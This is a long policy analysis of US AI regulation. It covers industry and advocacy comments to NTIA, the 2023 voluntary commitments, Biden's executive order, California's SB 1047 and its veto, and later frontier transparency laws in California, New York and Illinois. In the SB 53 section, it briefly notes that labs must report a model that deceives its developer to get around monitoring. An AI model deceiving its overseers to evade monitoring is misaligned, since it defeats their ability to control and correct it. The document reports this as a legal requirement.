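Advocacy groups wanted legal duties that the public could enforce. In its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life. Writing for the research institute Data & Society, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf argued in *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (2023) that people can't protect themselves from algorithms without a statutory right to inspect them and demand changes.

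NTIA sided with the advocates on audits. Its March 2024 report called for independent audits of high-risk systems, "nutrition labels" describing a system's training data and limits, and registries of high-risk uses and incidents, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replied in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that businesses should be hiring engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". The report's recommendations were not binding on companies.

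### A review of the comments

BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for business, reviewed the comments in an article for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. It sampled responses from industry, consumer groups and civil society and sorted their views into points of "overwhelming consensus" and "some disagreement". The article does not give the sample size, the selection method or the threshold for consensus. BBB National Programs had also filed its own comment, recommending the kind of certification it works on.

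The review reports near-universal support for a federal privacy law, government AI expertise and a publicly funded computing resource for researchers, but disagreement about whether audits should be compulsory and whether they should be internal or external. These findings match the filings. But the review also lists "self-regulation is preferable to government standard-setting" as an overwhelming consensus, which is hard to reconcile with the positions of CAIDP or Data & Society. Either the sample left out groups like these or the review interpreted their positions generously.

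The review also wrongly predicted that a rule requiring impact assessments would meet "little to no pushback" from industry. That September, Strayer told the Senate that ITI had objected to such requirements in a 2022 privacy bill as premature and far too broad.

### The national strategy consultation

The White House ran a separate consultation, OSTP's *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with a deadline of 7 July. It was meant to help write a national AI strategy, so it covered research and jobs as well as regulation. BSA used it to push again for a law requiring impact assessments, Politico's newsletter reported (Culhane, 2023, *BSA Calls for Federal AI Legislation in Comments to OSTP*). ITI suggested that the government build NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published that January, into federal contracts. The proposal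 would make following the framework a condition of doing business with the government, and it went further than most of what ITI said that year.

In July, TechNet (2023) repeated its June filing but no longer said that a federal privacy law "should precede AI-focused legislation". The privacy law now only had to be part of AI policy or pass at the same time. TechNet did not explain the change. The US Chamber kept the stricter position that Congress must pass a privacy law before taking any legislative action on AI. Congress had failed for years to pass one, so the Chamber's condition would have postponed an AI law indefinitely.

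### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises at the White House about AI safety. They said they would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour before release, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their models from theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks. Five days later, four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, where they could work on the details. Eight more companies made the promises in September.

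The testing promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies did not have to go back and test GPT-4. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on much the same issues came into force.

The government couldn't fine a company merely for breaking its word to the White House. The IAPP article pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception, which gives the commitments more force than ITI's 2017 principles. But the commission would still have to show that a company had broken a promise, and a promise to test models is easier to check than a promise to test them well.

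The same article said the commitments reaffirmed that self-regulation was "a viable solution" for AI, although the commitments anticipated regulation. The associations were slower to use this argument. SIIA had suggested a voluntary code of conduct in June, but it later praised the president's executive order for building on the commitments, treating them as a basis for government action. In September ITI argued that government should deal only with critical risks in specific uses and that the private sector was "already leading", but its evidence was companies' use of the NIST framework, not the commitments. In 2024 industry groups used the commitments to argue against a state bill, California's SB 1047.

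### The October executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went beyond the commitments by requiring any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. The government based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it demand information from industry. The threshold was ten times higher than the EU's and probably above the computation used to train any model then in use. Companies did not need the government's approval, as they would have under a licensing system.

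Anthropic had asked for something close to this in June. It told NTIA that labs should register large training runs with the government in advance and that outside experts should test models before release. None of the associations in the table above that answered NTIA had asked for either.

Reactions to the order varied a great deal:

- NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* called it a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy".
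- SIIA was "pleased with much" of it and thought it could guide Congress.
- U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023) dwelt on competition with China and asked for a risk-based framework reinforced by industry standards.
- Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), from a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, applauded the safety standards and testing requirements.

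These judgments cover a very long order and reveal little about the reporting duty in particular. They are also a poor guide to what the labs thought. Axios reported in *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice, which attacked the order, and to industry groups that welcomed it, so Meta could cite whichever statement suited it.

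President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which NetChoice celebrated.

### Open model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs private. The executive order required the Commerce Department to ask the public about the risks and benefits of publishing weights, and comments were due on 27 March 2024.

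The department received 326 comments, according to *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025). Individuals sent 241, and the 81 sent anonymously strongly favoured open models. Firms sent 30, research bodies 25, non-profits 17 and trade associations only nine.

A year earlier, BSA had said in its accountability filing that a developer should test an open model, assess its risks and document it before release, and that whoever deploys the model should be responsible after that. This works well when a company adapts an open model to sort its own paperwork, but badly when somebody removes the safeguards to help write malware, because that person will ignore a deployer's duties and the developer no longer has any. BSA would presumably reply that testing before release should catch the danger.

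In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring open models and not restricting them for the time being. This suited Meta and BSA, but the many individuals who wrote in favour of open models had asked for much the same thing.

### Substance or timing

TechNet calls compulsory audits premature, but the filings suggest it would not accept them even if auditors had standards and credentials. It also argued that the internal audits of sophisticated developers "far surpass third-party options". BSA went further, saying that the need to hand over confidential information could stop companies from hiring auditors even if standards and an accrediting body existed. Better standards would not remove either objection. TechNet was still calling the audits premature in 2026.

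The disagreement over licensing was clearly about substance, and waiting would not resolve it. OpenAI wanted rules to depend on a model's capabilities, regardless of its use, while the associations wanted them to depend on use. The associations' approach works well for a hiring tool, where the harm depends on what an employer does with it, but it does little about a model that could help someone build a weapon, since the developer may be the only party able to prevent that.

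Civil-society groups were also divided about licensing. According to the IAPP review, some supported licences for high-risk models, while others feared that licences would shut out new competitors and hand the market to the existing labs. Some of the suspicion was of OpenAI, which was asking for licensing. Marcus told the senators that OpenAI had promised to work free of any need for financial return but was now largely beholden to Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute had wanted labs to pause training of more powerful models, which neither OpenAI nor TechNet would accept.

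The split over licensing did not last. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

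## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety plan and to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and it let the state sue them if they didn't. It did not require a licence, which Altman had asked Congress to require of such companies nine months earlier. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, which campaign on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group.

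Several trade associations opposed SB 1047 from March until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Anthropic instead negotiated over the bill, and in August told Newsom that it was probably worth enacting. This was the first clear public split between a major AI lab and the associations over a specific bill.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt only with "critical harms", mainly mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight, through acts that would be crimes if a person committed them. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

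The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth as many calculations, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill probably covered no model then on the market.

Under SB 1047, a lab planning to spend $200 million on computing for a new model would have to take several steps before training it. The lab would have to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Before releasing the model, the lab would have to assess the danger, and it could not proceed if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Every year it would have to hire an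 outside auditor and send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior officer. It would have to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

If the lab breaks these rules and somebody dies as a result, the attorney general can seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, here $20 million. For a later violation, the penalty can be up to 30%, or $60 million. The attorney general can also ask a court for an order before any harm has happened.

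The bill also applied to companies that run large computing clusters, mostly cloud providers. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the provider had to record who was paying and for what purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's computing.

Most of these parts changed between the spring and the final vote. In the table, "fine-tuning" means training a finished model further on new data.

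| Part of the bill | March | June, after the Assembly privacy committee | August, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Same, and a fine-tuned model counts as new only above 3×10^25 calculations and $10 million |
| Safety determination | Before training, under penalty of perjury | None; all covered developers have the same duties | None; developers must take "reasonable care" |
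| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Leaves out modified copies that others control | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Cloud customer checks | Does the customer intend to deploy a covered model? | Does the customer intend to train one? | Same as June |
| Outside audits | Optional certification | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026, no certificate |
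| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board and an existing agency |
| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost | Same | Same percentages of computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat |

The safety determination caused the most trouble. Under the March version, according to California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, allowing for changes that other people might make later. If it could, it certified this to the state and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it could train the model only with safeguards in place and had to test it afterward.

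A redline of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that Wiener renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" in April. By early June the developer needed only to "provide reasonable assurance". The Assembly privacy committee then removed the exemption because it made little sense to ask a company to judge a model that did not exist yet.

### The coalition's letters

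The California Chamber of Commerce led the main opposition. Eight associations, including CCIA, SIIA and TechNet, signed its first letter on 26 March (CCIA, 2024). They wanted the federal government to handle the issue, and they objected that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk uses. They also argued that it was impossible to tell which models had "similar" performance, and that cloud providers would have to guess what their customers intended. They said that liability for what others did with a model would discourage companies from publishing its weights, and that the penalties, which included deleting the model, were too harsh.

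The coalition claimed that the bill would stop developers from training frontier models at all. It argued that developers had to declare a model safe before training it, but could not test it until they had trained it. In fact, a developer that had not declared its model safe could still train it under safeguards. The coalition dropped the argument from its May letter, which correctly explained that such developers would have to follow the safeguards, but it was using the argument again by June.

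The ten signatories of the 8 May letter, published by SIIA (2024), called the renaming of the safety determination "a distinction without a difference", and they were right, since the definition had barely changed. They also pointed out that the April amendments had made the bill harsher in places, for example by allowing punitive damages.

Over the summer, legislators addressed several of the coalition's complaints. They replaced the "similar performance" test with the $100 million floor and removed the threat of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. The final list of remedies no longer mentions deleting a model. Legislators also removed the pre-training determination, but this may not have pleased the coalition, because every covered developer now had the full duties, including any that would have qualified for the exemption.

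The amendments partly addressed other complaints. The shutdown duty no longer covered copies outside the developer's control, and penalties now required harm or an imminent threat, but developers still had some responsibility for what other people did with their models. The bill kept the cloud checks and the use of size to decide which models were risky, and it would still have regulated frontier models at the state level.

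In these letters the coalition never listed amendments that would end its opposition. On 23 August, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, it told legislators for the first time that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. It acknowledged only that the amendments had touched on perjury and the timing of training. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom for a veto on the same ground. They said they would support an executive order or a bill the next year, perhaps built on the new federal safety guidance. SIIA had signed the March and May letters but not the September one, and there is no public explanation why.

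The coalition's March letter already objected to regulating the technology itself, and no amendment could have met that objection without turning SB 1047 into a different bill. The coalition's timing only makes it look as though the amendments had been tried and had failed. Its practical complaints were still worth pressing, because they made the law less costly in case the coalition could not stop it.

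The late letters were also careless about the bill's text. In both, the coalition quoted the rule as requiring cloud providers to predict whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model, but the bill as passed says "train". A provider can more easily notice an enormous training run than predict how the customer will use the finished model. The coalition also complained that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but that is true only of campaigns that cause mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparably grave harm.

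Neither letter mentions the mandatory annual audits, which the Assembly had added before moving their start date up by two years. The California Chamber later argued against AB 1018 on the grounds that hardly any auditors existed. That argument applied at least as well to SB 1047, since nobody had audited a frontier model under a law like this.

### Associations outside the coalition

Chamber of Progress (2024) opposed the bill on 11 March, before the coalition's first letter. It said the bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. It also argued that the bill would entrench the biggest labs by placing heavier duties on anyone training a new model from scratch than on those building on existing models. It praised only CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

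In August it joined NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and five others in requesting a veto (NetChoice, 2024). They accepted that legislators had amended the bill in good faith, but said the amendments could not fix its basic fault, that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They called the harms it was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical" and complained that CalCompute had been reduced to a feasibility study.

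Two of their points were weak. They said developers would be at the mercy of regulators because nobody can determine the average market price of cloud computing, but the bill let each developer make its own reasonable assessment. They also cited research finding that language models can't learn new skills independently and so do not threaten humanity's existence. Much of the bill dealt with people using a model to do harm, which doesn't require independent learning.

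On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto. It said the bill was premature and duplicated federal work, and it was especially worried that small businesses would lose open models they could use to compete with larger firms.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the Assembly on 6 August. Parts of its letter closely follow the coalition's March letter, including a passage about developers having to certify that a model is safe even if someone removes its protections. The letter also quoted the "reasonably exclude the possibility" test, which was no longer in the bill by early June, and placed the Frontier Model Division in the wrong department. NVCA later signed the coalition's September letter, and its opposition was doubtless real, but the August letter is poor evidence of what investors thought of the bill as it stood in August.

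### The labs

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly a letter headed "support if amended". It agreed with the sponsors that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but thought the state knew too little to prescribe safety measures and might get them wrong. Anthropic's own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to one product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

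Anthropic therefore proposed replacing most enforcement before a disaster with liability after one. Companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but could decide what went in it. If a catastrophe followed and a poor plan materially contributed to it, the company would share the liability, even if somebody else misused the model. The proposal would reward companies for finding out which safety measures work. However, the incentive depends on a company taking the risk seriously beforehand, and Anthropic acknowledged that sceptics could choose not to prepare, at their own risk.

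Legislators adopted much of what Anthropic proposed. They removed the Frontier Model Division, dropped a rule on uniform prices for computing and models, added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and made the quality of a company's plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the cloud checks, which Anthropic thought duplicated federal requirements; the 72-hour deadline, which it had wanted to extend to 15 days; and whistleblower protection for contractors' employees, which it had wanted to remove.

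Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and about audit rules that could be implemented badly. It did not ask Newsom to sign. But TechNet, which Anthropic had joined in June, signed the September request for a veto.

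On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent its own letter opposing the bill. It said rules for frontier models should be federal because they affect national security and competition with China, and that states should stick to subjects such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centres. It objected to California agencies enforcing safety protocols, but did not say that writing or following one would be too burdensome. The compulsory licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 would also have been federal, so OpenAI's position was consistent in that respect. But the bill's duties were lighter than licensing, and OpenAI opposed them because state agencies would enforce them.

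Meta was mainly concerned about the bill's effect on open models. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that the bill required compliance with "standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google and Microsoft also sent legislators long letters opposing the bill. All three companies said little about its whistleblower protections, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

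Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted in late August that California should probably pass the bill. His post, xAI's lawsuit in Colorado and its partial signature of the EU code suggest that the company is more willing to accept rules on catastrophic risk than other kinds of rules.

### Did the bill only put existing promises into law?

In a press release after the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener said his bill, SB 1047, "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He was referring to promises like those made at the White House in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had also committed to publish safety frameworks.

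The claim is true of the bill's core. Anthropic said the required protocols resembled policies that it, OpenAI and Google already had, and that complying would be a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. It said a law would add to these policies because some companies still had none, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.

The rest of the bill went beyond the companies' White House commitments, which did not include annual outside audits, legal liability, incident reports to the attorney general or checks on cloud customers. A company could therefore sincerely support its commitments and oppose SB 1047.

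The associations cited the same promises as a reason to oppose the bill. In August the coalition told legislators that many of its members had signed the White House commitments because they supported a national approach, implying that a state law was unnecessary. In March it had also called the bill more far-reaching than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law. The comparison with foreign law was doubtful, because the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest models ten times lower. The August letter from Chamber of Progress and its allies was more careful, saying only that some of the bill's mandates exceeded the EU's. The compulsory outside audit was one of them.

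### Open models

The associations argued that no sensible company would publish a covered model's weights if it could be sued over changes other people made to the model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open software or models, shared this concern. They supported the bill's goals but wanted it amended to avoid harming the open-source community.

The final bill partly addressed this concern. It would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so a downloaded model would not have needed a kill switch. Developers also would not have had to report incidents involving modified copies they did not control.

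The dispute over liability was harder to resolve. In its August and September letters, the coalition compared an AI model to an engine, arguing that nobody requires an engine's designer to guarantee that no customer will ever build a dangerous car with it. Anthropic contrasted AI models with laptops. It argued that a laptop's manufacturer is not to blame if a terrorist uses one to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent that, but that a developer can train an AI model to refuse and so has a duty to try.

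The coalition was wrong that developers would be "automatically" liable, because the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. Anthropic's argument, though, works best for a model that stays on the company's own servers. Once the weights are public, others can train the refusals away with little computing. The Assembly committee estimated that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, or one part in 65 million, can start to change how a model behaves. Under the bill, the original developer would have stayed responsible until someone else's fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing as the original training. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of modifications.

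The August amendments may have made this less clear. The final definition of a modified copy mentions only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million, so, read literally, it excludes the cheaper fine-tuning that had caused concern. But a developer's protocol still had to address the risks of any later fine-tuning, so a court might well have held the developer responsible anyway.

The bill would therefore have made it riskier to publish the weights of the very largest models, as Meta feared. Whether that was a flaw depends on how dangerous those models would turn out to be. The bill probably did not cover smaller open models, including every open model published by August 2024.

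### Small companies

From the start, Wiener's office said that the duties did not apply to startups developing less powerful models. This assurance was weak in the spring because the bill had no cost threshold, so a startup could eventually have trained a covered model as computing got cheaper. The "similar performance" test would have covered efficient developers even sooner.

The $100 million floor fixed most of that. A startup that spent $40 million on computing for its own model, or $5 million adapting someone else's, would have had no duties under the bill. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but apart from inflation adjustments, only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

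The coalition then argued that the bill would hurt startups indirectly, by leaving them without the newest models to build on. That could happen only if the bill led developers to stop releasing those models or publishing their weights. This was possible, but the associations offered predictions rather than evidence.

### Federal primacy

OpenAI and nearly all the associations said that catastrophic risks were a federal matter, and several California Democrats in Congress agreed. Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter that welcomed the changes but still found "substantial problems" with the bill.

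The final text of SB 1047 left little room for direct conflict with the federal government. It did not apply where federal law preempted it or where it strictly conflicted with a company's federal contract, and it told developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. The complaint that the bill duplicated federal work was fairer, particularly for its checks on cloud customers.

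In August 2024, the coalition said the federal government "IS acting", citing an executive order, voluntary commitments and draft guidance. None of these was an act of Congress, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic had warned Newsom that Congress might not act in time, and it judged that risk better than the coalition did.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate by 29 to 9 the next day. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September.

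Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than their actual risks. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic tasks.

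The coalition had made both points since March, and the associations had for years asked governments to regulate uses instead of technology. Newsom may have reached the same view without them. His concern about small models also suggests a law that covers more developers, which the associations had not asked for.

Newsom rejected the argument that AI regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and said safety protocols must be adopted, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by Wiener's office. Wiener introduced a narrower bill,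 SB 53, in 2025.

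## Frontier transparency and audit laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the safety plans of SB 1047 but dropped most of the provisions that would have enforced them. The largest AI developers have to publish a plan for avoiding catastrophes and follow it, but the law doesn't require them to build a shutdown switch or pay damages if something goes wrong. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

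Trade associations opposed all three bills. Much of the argument was about third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether a developer has followed its plan. All three bills included an audit requirement at some stage. California and New York dropped it, and Illinois kept it with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The common design

The final versions of the three laws are close relatives. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois borrowed heavily from both. Each law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and each puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must:

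- publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights, and then comply with that framework;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments;
- send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents.

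A company that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million only has to report incidents and publish a basic report with each model.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

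A lab with $3 billion in revenue might promise in its framework to test whether every new model can help make biological weapons. If it then releases a model without running the test, the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If the lab had never promised the test, skipping it would not have been a violation, because the laws don't prescribe which tests to run. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines, but only after harm or an imminent threat.

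Someone also has to discover that the lab skipped the test. The lab writes its own public report, so the report might not mention the omission. An employee might tell the attorney general, and California and Illinois protect employees who do. An auditor with access to the lab's records would look for the missing test even if nobody complained.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final version | Illinois SB 315 |
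|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
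| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

The incident-reporting requirements are weaker than they look, because a lab has to report the theft of its newest model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered any unauthorised access. San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that California's legislators narrowed the definition in the weeks before they passed the bill, and that New York later copied the change. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, had deliberately written it to cover theft before anyone was hurt. Even without an injury, a lab still has to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

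BSA (2025) had complained in August that SB 53 would require a report if a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to the weights and the employee changed nothing. The complaint was fair, but legislators could have addressed it by excluding only accidents, and they excluded theft as well.

### California adds an audit and removes it

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group of academics and policy experts to advise him on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual audits to SB 53. Auditors would have checked whether each developer complied with its own safety protocol. According to the committee's July analysis, audits would start only in 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of auditors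 time to grow.

BSA still called the audits premature, although they were more than four years away. In its letter of 21 August, it repeated its 2023 objections about missing standards and confidential information. It added that the bill's definitions were too vague for anyone to assess compliance, and that giving auditors access to the model itself could create a security risk.

Legislators had removed the audits from the bill by 5 September. The September analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists this among the changes they made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a problem has no special protection under the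 bill. It is not public which lobbyist obtained which change. Senator Wiener did not respond to the San Francisco Public Press's records request, and the legislature declined to release his correspondence.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Washington. It mainly argued that, without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with each other. It also suggested three later improvements, none of which involved audits: a better way than computing power to decide which models to cover, more detail about developers' tests, and a way for regulators to update the rules. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly and that it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill.

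The September analysis records these positions, among others:

| Position on SB 53 | AI labs | Trade associations | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Anthropic | None | Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action (the sponsors), Future of Life Institute, Common Sense Media |
| Oppose unless amended | None | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | None |
| Oppose | None | BSA, Chamber of Progress, CTA, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | None |

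The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest amendments. BSA's letter, for instance, was about a draft that still had the audits and the lower revenue threshold. But Anthropic, a TechNet member, had now disagreed with the association on two California bills.

The California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet updated their position. In a joint letter on the September text, they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and named the changes they still wanted, which the coalition against SB 1047 had never done. They asked for 60 days to fix violations before any fine, a more flexible deadline for incident reports, and a clear statement that a developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry, arguing that existing law already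 protects employees who report illegal or unsafe conduct. The working group had already answered that argument. A lab that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be doing something dangerous without breaking any law, so a rule covering only illegal conduct wouldn't protect an employee who reports it.

Their main complaint was that the bill exempted small developers. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with far fewer resources than large American companies, and quoted the working group's own warning against thresholds based on company size. The complaint was reasonable, but it is in tension with a letter CCIA had signed four months earlier, which said New York's bill would hurt "upstart" developers most. The two complaints could both be right if the ideal law covered only dangerous models, whoever made them. But neither state had a reliable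 way to identify those models in advance, and in 2024 the coalition had criticized SB 1047's attempt to cover models of "similar" performance as impossible to apply.

On 24 September Encode (2025) and 22 other advocacy groups, many of which campaign on children's safety online, urged Newsom to sign. They compared AI to social media, whose harms legislators had noticed too late, and went through the working group's recommendations to show how SB 53 followed them. They left out independent evaluation, which the bill no longer required. By then Newsom could only sign or veto the bill as passed, so objecting to the missing audit requirement would have done little good.

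### Who wanted New York's audit removed

The audit in New York's bill was the most demanding of the three. Under the March 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer would have needed its first audit as soon as the law took effect, 90 days after enactment. The auditor would have checked compliance with the whole section on transparency and safety, which banned releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The auditor would therefore have had to judge whether the model was safe enough to release, as well as whether the developer had followed its plan.

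On 12 May, nine signatories asked legislators to reconsider the bill. Their letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, cites the audit clause by section number as an example of rules it says would slow developers and keep new ones out. Five trade associations signed: BSA, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and SIIA. The others were Engine, which lobbies for startups, the think tanks R Street and TechFreedom, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed in a personal capacity.

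The audit requirement was no longer in the bill when legislators passed it in June, although two later accounts say otherwise. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December included the audit and whistleblower protections, and that she then negotiated them away. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise says that New York passed an audit requirement and then quietly removed it. But neither provision is in the text that both houses passed, which the New York State Senate publishes.

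The best-known campaign against the RAISE Act came too late to have removed the audit clause. It was run by Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. The San Francisco Public Press dates the wider lobbying campaign from mid-2025 and describes a three-month push aimed largely at Hochul. The five associations are the best-documented opponents of the clause from before June, but their letter asked legislators to reconsider the whole bill, and no public record shows what the sponsors discussed with whom.

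Legislators addressed several of the letter's other complaints in the same revision. They replaced fines based on a company's computing costs with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, limited the law to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what others did with its model.

On 3 June, CCIA (2025) had also objected to a provision that voided any contract shifting a developer's liability to its users. CCIA pointed out that open-source licences nearly always release the authors from liability, because the authors never meet most of their users. Legislators deleted this provision too. Yet on 17 June, when CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill, it said the bill would still eliminate the legal protections that developers use to manage this risk. CCIA's request seems to have described an older draft, as the California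 coalition's last letters did in 2024.

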